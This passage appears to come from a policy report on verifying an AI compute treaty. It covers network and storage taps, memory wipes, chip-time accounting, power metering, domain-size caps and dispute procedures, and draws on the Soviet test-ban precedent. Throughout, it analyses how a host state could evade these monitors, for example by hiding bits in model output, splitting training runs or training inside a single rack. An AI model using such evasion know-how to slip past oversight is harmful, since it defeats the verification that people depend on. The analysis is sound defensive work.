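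A TPU pod is already much closer to the scale of frontier training runs. It could do half of Grok 4's estimated training compute in 180 days, and pass 10^26 operations in 68. For now, the pod is a more serious blind spot than the rack, although few operators have one.

How much a single rack matters depends on the treaty's threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can limit total operations or processing speed, but they do not propose a figure. A US order temporarily required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). No rack in the table could reach that in 180 days. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that a Vera Rubin rack could pass in 24 days and a GB300 rack in about 80.

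Memory would not prevent such a run. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 10.7 TB for a model with 671 billion parameters. Cankaya cites 13.5 TB of fast GPU memory for an NVL72 rack of the GB200 generation, enough to hold this and some intermediate results.

### Two ways to tap copper

Electrical signals weaken and blur quickly in copper. On the newest links they can lose 45 decibels, leaving about one part in 30,000 of their power. The receiver needs sophisticated electronics to recover the bits, so a copper tap has to be active. Cankaya considers two places where the data is already digital.

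One possible capture point is the switch chip that joins the GPUs, such as Nvidia's NVSwitch. Its maker could add circuits that copy a sample of the traffic to a monitoring port. The circuits would take up little space on the chip, and they wouldn't delay the original data, which would follow its usual path. But adding them requires a new chip, which only the switch's maker can design. If the copying is fixed in the silicon, the host can't turn it off the way it could turn off port mirroring. The verifier would still have to trust the maker, which may answer to the host's government.

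The other place to copy the data is a retimer, a chip in the cable's path that reconstructs a weakened signal and sends it on at full strength. Standard retimers have no output for a copy of the data, so a retimer maker would have to add one. The verifier would then depend on that company instead of the switch maker. Current retimers of this type add about 60 nanoseconds per hop, and Cankaya expects a longer delay on the newest links. A message between two GPUs crosses one copper link to the switch and another from it, so retimers on both would add at least 120 nanoseconds. GPUs that share one model wait for one another many times per token, so the delays add up.

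Retimers may not fit the Kyber rack. 龙 reports that connecting 144 GPUs with copper would take more than 20,000 cables, so Nvidia plans a board that the computing and switch modules plug into directly. The verifier would have no cable to interrupt and would need Nvidia to build the retimers into the rack.

Cankaya expects either kind of tap to be costly and complex, with at least a year of preparation before manufacturing can start. Neither could record everything, because the interconnect of a GB200 NVL72 carries up to 130 terabytes per second. At that rate, even a 0.01% sample would fill more than a petabyte of storage a day. The data may also be unreadable. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a trusted execution environment that covers the whole rack, including NVLink, and the host would have to turn this environment off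 to make the tapped data readable.

Traffic between the racks of the eight-rack NVL576 runs over fibre, so the verifier could also place splitters there to catch a job that spans several racks. Cankaya thinks the monitoring branch would probably need an amplifier at the speeds of next-generation optical links.

### What entered and what left

Without a copper tap, the verifier can still monitor the domain from outside. Cankaya argues that north-south and storage taps keep most of their value even if the verifier can't see inside the rack. A secret training run, for example, would normally have to load data and save checkpoints over the storage fabric.

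The volume of training data would not reveal the run. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, is 60 TB. Spread over 180 days, that is less than 4 MB/s, which is negligible on a storage network that can carry terabits per second. So the verifier has to match the data to a declared purpose. A host could also train on data it had loaded for an honest job, or use reinforcement learning, where the model generates most of its own training data. In both cases, the storage records might show nothing unusual until the host saved the new weights.

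Storage taps cannot detect extra use of a declared model, as Cankaya acknowledges, because the model is already loaded. The edge gateway can catch the answers as they leave, but a short answer can take a great deal of computation. At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, a tenth of a 72-GPU rack produces about 1.2 billion tokens a day. A host could use all of them for reasoning about a weapon design and send out only a 10,000-token report.

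### Memory challenges and wipes

A network tap records data in transit, while a memory challenge tests what data a machine holds. The verifier asks for a randomly chosen piece of the memory's declared contents, and the machine must return it before a deadline too short to fetch it from elsewhere.

Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own main memory in about 70–200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one to two microseconds. With carefully tuned equipment, random variation in the response should be small enough to tell the two apart. However, Cankaya knows of no demonstration of this between servers, and most earlier methods need a probe very close to the memory. Inside a scale-up domain, chips can read one another's memory over the fast interconnect, so it would be more practical to treat the whole domain as one memory. Cankaya expects a single probe for each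 domain to cost far less than the hardware it monitors.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes challenges that run alongside normal work. The verifier stores a known block of data in the GPU's memory, then sends random numbers at unpredictable times. The GPU must combine each number with the stored data and return a short digest, and the verifier checks both the answer and the response time. Kimpson and colleagues point out that active schemes of this type run their probes on the operator's untrusted hardware.

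In a memory wipe, the verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data that the host cannot compress, then asks for random samples to check that the machine holds nothing else. In a rack with 13.5 TB of memory, a hidden 70 GB model would displace about 0.5% of the random data. If every sample from the missing part exposes the host, about 580 samples give a 95% chance of detection. The verifier has to keep the whole domain full at the same time, or the host could move the hidden model from one server to another ahead of the wipe.

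After initial experiments with Nvidia H200 GPUs, samdorey estimates in *Memory Wipes* that wiping a GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow. Wiping one GB200 compute tray, the unit that slides into the rack, would take about 43 minutes if it had no disks or other permanent storage. Wiping all the trays simultaneously once a week would take up about 0.4% of the rack's working time without disks and 14% with them, which is a good reason to keep disks out of the racks.

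Weekly wipes would limit a secret run to the computation the domain could do in seven days, unless the host saved a checkpoint outside the domain. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3 × 10^23 operations for a Vera Rubin rack and 1 × 10^25 for an Ironwood pod. Daily wipes would cut the pod's figure to about 1.5 × 10^24, but would take up at least 3% of the pod's working time if each wipe took as long as it does on a GB200 tray.

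The storage taps must record all data loaded back in after a wipe, or the host could restore its secret checkpoint along with the declared model. Cankaya also lists spare flash memory, which a wipe may not reach, as an open problem. Wipes don't address extra use of a declared model, because the host reloads that model openly.

### Accounting for chip time

If the verifier knows how much work a domain can do and how much of its time the declared work took, it can calculate how much time is unexplained. Suppose a 72-GPU rack can produce 144,000 tokens per second, and the records show an average of 100,000. The remaining 31% of capacity might be idle time or secret work, or the declared requests might have been unusually demanding.

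Cankaya proposes simulating the hardware and comparing the simulation with the hardware's recorded output. The simulation would track how much memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic capacity each declared job used. Replay could supply many of the details for the simulation, including how the host divided the model among chips. The method in Cankaya's paper on bit-exact inference could often supply the batch size as well, but that paper does not cover chip time. The simulation proposal is only a sketch and depends on work that other researchers had not yet published.

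The accounts would have to be accurate for large domains. If 10% of an Ironwood pod's capacity remained unexplained for 180 days, the host could use it for about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The host could also exaggerate how much capacity its declared work requires by running it with inefficient software. The verifier should therefore measure how much capacity a sample of declared jobs needs on the same type of hardware with efficient software.

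Accounting for chip time is the most direct check on extra use of a declared model, since secret answers take chip time too, but they may take very little. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) notes that memory bandwidth limits a model when it writes answers, whereas arithmetic limits it when it reads prompts. While writing, the chips spend much of their time fetching the weights, and one fetch can serve a whole batch of requests. A host could therefore add a few undeclared requests to a batch without slowing it much. The declared work would still explain almost all the chip time, and the verifier would have to detect the larger batch from rounding errors in the model's calculations.

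Idle time is easier to verify when it comes in long stretches. The verifier could fill the memory of supposedly idle chips with random data, leaving no room for a model, and repeatedly check that the data was still there until the host needed the chips again. Gaps of a few seconds between requests are too short for this.

### Measuring power

Every operation uses energy, so a trusted meter on the power cable might show how much work the chips did. But the energy per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit operation and 0.79 for an 8-bit one. Even with 16-bit numbers throughout, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the values involved. A host can run its declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for secret work. The meter reading then matches what an honest but less efficient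 run could have used.

Kimpson and colleagues calculate β, the largest amount of hidden work that the meter cannot rule out. It is a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format:

β = the smaller of (s × h + b) and γ × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The expression s × h + b is the energy limit, where s reflects the uncertain energy cost of declared work and b reflects uncertainty about background power. On the A100, s is about 2.1 and b is about 0.26. The other expression is the time limit, because hidden work must fit into the time declared work leaves free. The factor γ is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

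The two limits meet when h is 0.42, where β is 1.16. In this worst case, the meter can't rule out hidden work exceeding what the whole machine could do in the declared format. The calculation combines the conditions most favourable to the host, and perhaps no single attack could achieve all of them. In a test, hidden work reached 0.41 of the machine's capacity with no more total energy than an honest run. When h is 1, β is zero, because a machine fully busy with declared work has no time for hidden work.

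Other evidence can lower β. If the verifier reruns the declared work and measures its energy use, the worst case falls to about 0.34. That case assumes the hidden operations are multiplications by zero, which use the least energy but are useless to the host. If the verifier assumes instead that the hidden work resembles the language-model computations in the study, β falls to 0.071, and a better estimate of background power lowers it to 0.059. But rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and nobody can yet measure that in a way a hostile host couldn't manipulate. If the clock speed is unknown, β stays near 1. An antenna beside the rack might be able to pick up the clock signal.

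Even the lowest figure, 0.059, could matter in a large domain. If it applied to an Ironwood pod, that fraction of peak capacity over 180 days would be 3.9 × 10^25 operations, about as many as the Llama 3.1 run. This is only an illustration, because the measurements come from individual A100s and Kimpson and colleagues do not offer a version for a whole facility.

The timing of power use can reveal more about training than the total does. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* looks for the regular rhythm of training steps hidden among declared inference. The best disguise found in that study escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, but required 93% more computation to reach the same result. With that overhead, 180 days on an Ironwood pod would achieve only as much as 1.4 × 10^26 operations of undisguised training. The method targets training in which the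 chips work in step, so it wouldn't detect secret inference.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests whether the current drawn by an H200 matches the declared type of work. The current pattern for writing answers stayed stable over five days. The check wrongly flagged 5 of 850 time windows, each at the start of a run. Declared work had suspicion scores between 0.39 and 0.68, while undeclared work, including jobs that ran alongside declared ones, scored between 0.66 and 0.71. But extra, undeclared answers from the declared model would probably match the expected pattern because they are the same type of work.

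### Limiting the size of a domain

A treaty could instead keep domains too small to matter. If T is the largest training run the treaty would tolerate in secret, U the utilisation and t the time in seconds, the highest acceptable peak speed for one domain is

T ÷ (U × t)

A limit of 1.6 exaflops corresponds to 10^25 operations in 180 days at 40% utilisation. A Vera Rubin rack is just below this limit, while the eight-rack NVL576 and the Ironwood pod far exceed it. The limit would be 16 exaflops for 10^26 operations, which only the largest pods exceed, and 0.16 exaflops for 10^24, which fewer than ten Rubin GPUs can reach. A limit on operations per second would stay useful for longer than a limit on the number of chips, because a Rubin GPU is more than three times as fast as its predecessor.

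Weekly wipes would allow much larger domains. If t is seven days instead of 180, the limit for 10^25 rises to about 41 exaflops, close to the speed of an Ironwood pod. The treaty could let operators choose between small domains and larger ones with frequent wipes.

Existing systems would need physical changes. Removing the fibres between a TPU pod's racks and its optical switches would leave separate racks of 64 chips, each with about 0.3 exaflops. In an Nvidia rack, a technician would have to disconnect part of the NVLink cabling, and inspectors would need to check that nobody had reconnected it. Honest users would lose some speed, but large models can run well without a large tightly coupled group. Cankaya cites DeepSeek's service, which spread a single copy of its model over 18 eight-GPU servers to generate answers. These servers communicated over the switched network, where taps can reach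 the traffic.

The makers want larger domains, but James reports that Nvidia has no proven way to extend Rubin Ultra beyond its current rack design, which may give negotiators some time.

A limit on domain size works only if taps or caps cover the links between domains, because low-communication training could otherwise combine many domains. The limit also doesn't prevent extra use of a declared model, since any domain large enough to serve that model to customers can also run it for the host.

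## Choosing capture points and acting on contradictory records

No verifier could install every kind of monitor at every site in the first years of a treaty, so it has to choose which to install first and how to deal with the evasions that those monitors miss. The table shows how well six capture points resist the five evasions. "Only if" marks a condition that the verifier has to meet by other means, such as inspections or replay.

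| Capture point | Hidden physical path | False device reports | Decoys and hidden messages | Known route without a tap | Work inside a scale-up domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | Fails: a hidden device reports nothing | Only if the verifier's taps check them | Fails: a byte count has no content | Only if every port reports truthfully | Fails: permitted work fills these links too |
| Port mirroring | Fails: traffic bypasses the switch | Only if an independent count shows no missing packets | Only if replay explains the copies | Fails: too little capacity to copy every port | Fails: traffic never reaches the switch |
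| Passive taps, scale-out fabric | Only if an enclosure surrounds each pod | Resists: light comes straight from the fibre | Only if replay explains the samples | Only if every link has a splitter | Fails: traffic never reaches the fibre |
| Storage taps | Only if inspectors find every hidden drive and cable | Resists: light comes straight from the fibre | Only if files match the declared models and data | Only if the other networks have taps | Only if the job loads or saves a file |
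| Edge gateway | Only if it is the sole way out | Resists: both sides check its output | Only if replay is exact | Resists: every declared exit leads to it | Only if results leave over the network |
| Copper taps | Fails: other links can join the same chips | Only if the verifier can trust the chip's maker | Only if the data is readable and replay explains it | Only if every link in the domain has one | Only if a manufacturer builds them |

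Just four of the 30 cells are unconditional, and even those assume that nobody has tampered with the verifier's own equipment.

The best reason to start at the edge gateway is that inspectors can plausibly rule out hidden paths there. Every capture point is vulnerable to such paths, but at the edge inspectors have one outer wall and at most a few hundred links to check. Inside a large site, they would have to account for about 200,000 fibres or enclose every pod.

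Passive taps on the scale-out fabric cannot detect work that stays inside a scale-up domain, and adding more splitters doesn't help. Before paying for these taps, the verifier should calculate how much work one domain could do in secret. If that is enough to break the treaty, the money would be better spent on smaller domains or regular memory wipes.

The edge gateway stops hidden messages only if replay is exact. With approximate replay, a site with 200,000 GPUs could hide up to 40 Mbit/s in its answers. Three other capture points in the same column also depend on replay, so one flaw in the replay software could weaken all four at once. A verifier that counted them as four separate layers of defence would overestimate its protection.

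### Cost and order of installation

In April 2026, Cankaya estimated that edge taps would cost less than 0.01% of the total cost of the facility, storage taps about 0.3–0.5%, and taps on the optical links between accelerators (the scale-out fabric) 0.2–1.5%, depending on the level. For a site like xAI's Colossus 1, which cost about $9.3 billion for 200,000 GPUs, that is under $1 million at the edge, $28–47 million for storage and $19–140 million for the scale-out fabric. All three together would cost at most about 2% of the total. Cankaya sets an upper limit of 5% and would ideally keep the cost below 1%.

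These figures cover only materials, not the guards, cameras, inspections and enclosures needed to stop hidden paths. They also come from a proponent, since Cankaya is designing such a system and the note ends by asking people to help build it.

The edge estimate allows for 100 times the expected user traffic, which about 300 transceivers and 150 FPGAs could handle for $885,000. That covers devices that hash traffic, but not the duplicate processors in the Secure Gateway Device or the hard drives on which the host keeps its data for later challenges. At the drive price given in the gateway design, storing a year of worst-case traffic for a site of this size would cost about €45 million, some 50 times the cost of the taps.

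The storage estimate depends on pods sharing recorders. The storage links of a 256-GPU pod can carry 25.6 Tbit/s, but Cankaya assumes average use of 6% and provides enough recording capacity for 12%. If many pods loaded files at once, the recorders would overflow, and the host could transfer an undeclared file without it being recorded. The host would therefore have to stagger its transfers, which the taps can confirm. The parts cost $35,000–60,000 for a pod worth about $12 million. An appendix to the note gives a higher total of 0.6–0.75% of the pod's value, which matches the listed parts only if the pod also needs about $40,000 of new transceivers.

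For the scale-out fabric, random sampling between pods costs about $25,000 per pod, or 0.2%. Tapping the links inside pods can require different optics. Replacing the installed optics costs around 1% of the facility, but ordering suitable ones from the start adds only about 0.1%. States that expect to join a treaty could save money by ordering suitable optics now.

Cankaya proposes installing edge taps first, then storage taps within about a year, or within months if the need is urgent, and scale-out taps over several years. The main bottlenecks are optical selectors and single-mode transceivers, which work with the type of fibre best suited to splitters. Cankaya's total of about 390,000 selectors is the number needed for the 100 million H100-equivalent chips expected by 2027. The 15 million chips that the estimate starts from would need about 58,600. Making that many would take about six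 years at the 2023 production rate of 10,000 a year, or 14 months at the 50,000 a year forecast for 2029.

Refitting the storage links for those 15 million chips would take 7.5 million transceivers, about a tenth of the 71 million fast transceivers analysts projected for 2026. Refitting one level of the scale-out fabric would take 30 million. Splitter supply should not be a problem, since China Mobile alone accounts for about 200 million splitters over three years.

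This order suits a treaty that restricts who may use a model, because a forbidden service has to send out answers continually. A treaty that limits training needs storage taps almost as early, since a secret training run may have nothing to send out for months. While selectors are scarce, the verifier could cap the links between pods and use counters to decide which racks to inspect.

Despite the equipment's low cost, not all of it is ready. The edge gateway has run only as a simulation, and Harack and colleagues think rules on data-center computation can't be verified today but could be after a few years of serious effort. Installing the first taps within months would provide useful evidence, but not a complete verification system.

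### A site declared as inference-only

Suppose a host declares that a site with 100 pods serves only approved models, and that each pod serves its own users without help from the others. Cankaya suggests that the monitored boundary at inference sites can be as small as one pod, so that the heaviest traffic never has to cross a tap. The verifier would put a gateway on each pod's outside connection and taps on its storage links. The operator would disconnect the fibres between pods, which this service doesn't need, so the verifier would save the cost of scale-out taps.

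A pod of 256 GPUs that writes 385,000 tokens per second sends its users about 0.77 Gbit/s (96 MB/s), mostly the text wrapped around each token. An ordinary 10 Gbit/s network card could monitor this traffic, but the rate is nearly 100 times the 1 MB/s threshold for training between pods. At that speed, an 18 GB compressed update would take just over three minutes to send. Blocking direct connections between pods would not stop the host from sending updates, because it could relay them through a server outside the building. The verifier therefore has to rely on replay to show that everything a pod sends is an answer from its declared model.

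The strongest remaining evasion is extra use of an approved model, which the storage taps can't detect. A forbidden 10,000-token report contains 160,000 bits. If the host hides 0.1 bit in each token of ordinary answers, it can hide the whole report in 1.6 million tokens, which the pod writes in about four seconds.

Exact replay would limit this evasion the most. If it cut hidden communication to the 100 bit/s that Cankaya guesses is achievable at the edge, sending the same report would take about 27 minutes. That rate is too low to serve many users secretly but still enough for a small team, so the verifier would also need to account for chip time to limit how much computation could go into each report.

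### A site allowed to train under a limit

At a second site, the treaty allows training runs of up to 10^25 operations, and the host uses Nvidia's 72-GPU Vera Rubin racks. Each run spans many pods, so the links between them must stay open. The verifier needs an edge gateway, storage taps that record every checkpoint, and splitters with random sampling on every link between pods.

A host could try to pass off one large run as two smaller ones. After 9 × 10^24 operations, it would declare the run finished, then start a "new" run that secretly continues from the same weights. Replaying random segments would probably miss this, because every segment is genuine and only the starting point is false. To catch a related trick, in which a host joins segments of different runs, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment. They also list verifiably random starting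 weights as a safeguard. If the host and verifier generated those weights together, the "new" run would fail at its first checkpoint.

The strongest remaining evasion is to continue a declared run inside one rack, where the scale-out taps record nothing. A Vera Rubin rack could perform about 7.5 × 10^24 operations in 180 days, too few to reach the 10^25 limit from scratch. But if a declared model stopped at 9 × 10^24, one rack could perform the remaining 10^24 operations in 24 days.

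Weekly memory wipes would restrict this evasion. Between wipes, the rack could add about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of the limit, and it would lose that progress unless the host got a checkpoint past the storage taps. The treaty could instead set the declared limit low enough to leave room for whatever one rack might add, but over 180 days that margin would use up three quarters of the allowance, so wipes look much less burdensome. On a Google Ironwood pod, weekly wipes would come too late, because the pod could reach the limit of 10^25 operations in about seven days.

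### When records disagree

At either site, some records will contradict each other. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling a fault from an attempt to cheat the attribution problem. Deterrence weakens when a host can easily blame cheating on a fault, but if the verifier treats every technical error as a violation, false alarms will wreck the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

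Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice, but does not say what the investigation would involve. Baker and colleagues list several increasingly severe responses it could include.

Suppose a storage tap at the inference site records a pod saving a 140 GB file that the host never declared. The file is the right size for a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter. The host says a server crashed and saved the contents of its memory.

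The verifier should first rule out a fault in its own equipment. Both sides preserve the data immediately so routine deletion can't destroy it. The verifier checks the tap's record numbers for gaps, measures the light level and sends a known pattern through the tap. A broken recorder would probably have garbled other traffic around the same time. If the contradiction comes from a replay instead, the verifier can repeat the replay on a different machine.

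If the tap works, the verifier compares capture points that are unlikely to share an error. Agreement between the host's counters proves little, because the host can subtract the same traffic from all of them. Two taps with the same receiver chip may also share a flaw, so a second tap from another supplier would be better evidence. If that tap shows no file, the first tap is probably faulty. If both taps show the file but the storage server's counters don't, the counters are wrong, which is a more serious problem than one undeclared file. If all the records show the file, it is real, and only the host's explanation is in dispute.

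The host must then load the file into the isolated environment, where its contents have to match the tap's hashes. A memory dump should contain the declared model and recent requests, which the verifier can check against other records. As with any other challenge, missing data counts as a failure.

The verifier can also challenge more of the pod's other records. Baker and colleagues suggest temporarily raising the sampling rate wherever a finding is ambiguous. If 0.1% of the records are false, 100 checks have a 9.5% chance of finding one, and 1,000 have a 63% chance. The extra checks burden the host, which gives it a reason to keep careful records.

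If the explanation still doesn't hold up, inspectors examine the hardware. They guard the rack, then remove the server and the tap with both sides present. Cankaya wants optical parts to be replaceable during operation, so that inspectors can send them to a laboratory at a moment's notice. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a nuclear facility's entire physical inventory, which is slow and costly. The closest equivalent for a pod would be to secure the evidence, wipe the pod's memory and monitor the reload. This wouldn't explain the old file, but the verifier would again know what the pod contains.

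Further escalation is mostly political. A standing commission of experts from both sides could consider the evidence, and the parties could let more people inspect the host's declarations directly. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the host switch off the suspected chips during the investigation. Cankaya estimates a cost of $100,000 a day for one 256-GPU pod. At that rate, pausing a 200,000-GPU site would cost about $78 million a day, so a pause should cover as little equipment as possible and require the approval of more than one party.

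Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties to deter a host from repeated violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. The parties could give the host an allowance of unexplained events and require closer monitoring once the host used it up. The verifier would then not have to prove intent in every case. The verifier would also need an allowance for faults in its taps, because it could use them as a pretext for demanding more access.

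### How many faults to tolerate

The right allowance depends on how often innocent faults occur. In the earlier example of random link sampling, if innocent faults affect one capture in 100,000, they cause about 26 mismatches a month in one pod and about 20,000 across the 780 pods of a 200,000-GPU site. Treating each one as a violation would make the treaty unworkable.

The parties might instead allow 40 mismatches per pod each month. An honest host's pod would exceed that by chance about once in 250 months, so the whole site would have about three false alarms a month. The allowance would easily catch a host that used one fibre for secret traffic 1% of the time, because that adds about 100 mismatches. But the low-communication training run from the same example adds fewer than three, so it would push the pod over the allowance in only about 2% of months.

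If better equipment cut innocent faults to one in 10 million captures, an honest pod would average 0.26 mismatches a month, and the parties could allow just two. If λ is the average number of mismatches and they occur independently, the chance of more than two is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

An honest pod has a 0.24% chance of exceeding the allowance in a given month, which means about two false alarms a month across the site. The secret training run raises λ to about 3, which gives the pod a 58% chance of exceeding the allowance in one month and an over 99% chance in six. These figures assume that the verifier replays every capture and recognises all the secret data.

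The host can't justify the larger allowance by blaming cosmic rays. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors, one that found at most about one error per billion hours of device operation and another that found at most about 30. At the higher rate, 256 devices would have one error in about 15 years. Even if each GPU counted as 100 devices, the pod would have only about one error every two months, so the host would need another explanation for 26 a month.

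Testing before the treaty takes effect should show which faults are common and what causes them. The verifier should repeat the tests on its own copy of the equipment, because a host could exaggerate the fault rate to make cheating easier to hide.

### The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests

Such an allowance has a precedent in arms control. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Neither side could predict the exact yield of a weapon, so they agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Van der Vink and Paine note that this allowance became known as the "whoops" clause. Either party could still request consultations about a breach, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

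The clause covered uncertainty about the explosions, but the two sides also disagreed about the measurements. American experts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of miles away. The rock beneath the American test site in Nevada weakens these waves more than the rock beneath the main Soviet site, so formulas based on Nevada overestimated Soviet yields. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that the Soviets had been wrongly accused of cheating because such differences were not accounted for.

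By contrast, *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, described remote seismic estimates as too inaccurate for effective verification. The American alternative was CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave close to the explosion. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* reports that the US administration opposed ratification unless the Soviet Union accepted better verification, but observed the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment later studied how much seismic stations inside the monitored country could help.

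According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two states had to agree on a verification system before ratification and ran joint experiments to develop one. The treaty came into force in 1990, 16 years after they signed it.

The parties to an AI treaty should conduct joint experiments before any dispute arises. The host could run known training and inference jobs while both sides record the traffic, so that they can agree on how each kind of work appears in the records. Otherwise they might accept the same byte counts but disagree about what the chips were doing, much as the superpowers disagreed about how many kilotons a seismic signal represented.

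An accusation is also harder to settle when only one side has the evidence. Connecticut Public (2026) reports a US allegation that China secretly tested a nuclear weapon. A US official declined to say whether the government had any intelligence beyond the public seismic readings, so outsiders cannot easily judge the claim. In Cankaya's design, both sides receive and store the same hashes, so neither can later produce a different record unnoticed. The treaty should still specify what evidence can support an accusation. Secret intelligence might justify a closer inspection, but other states would want evidence they could check themselves.
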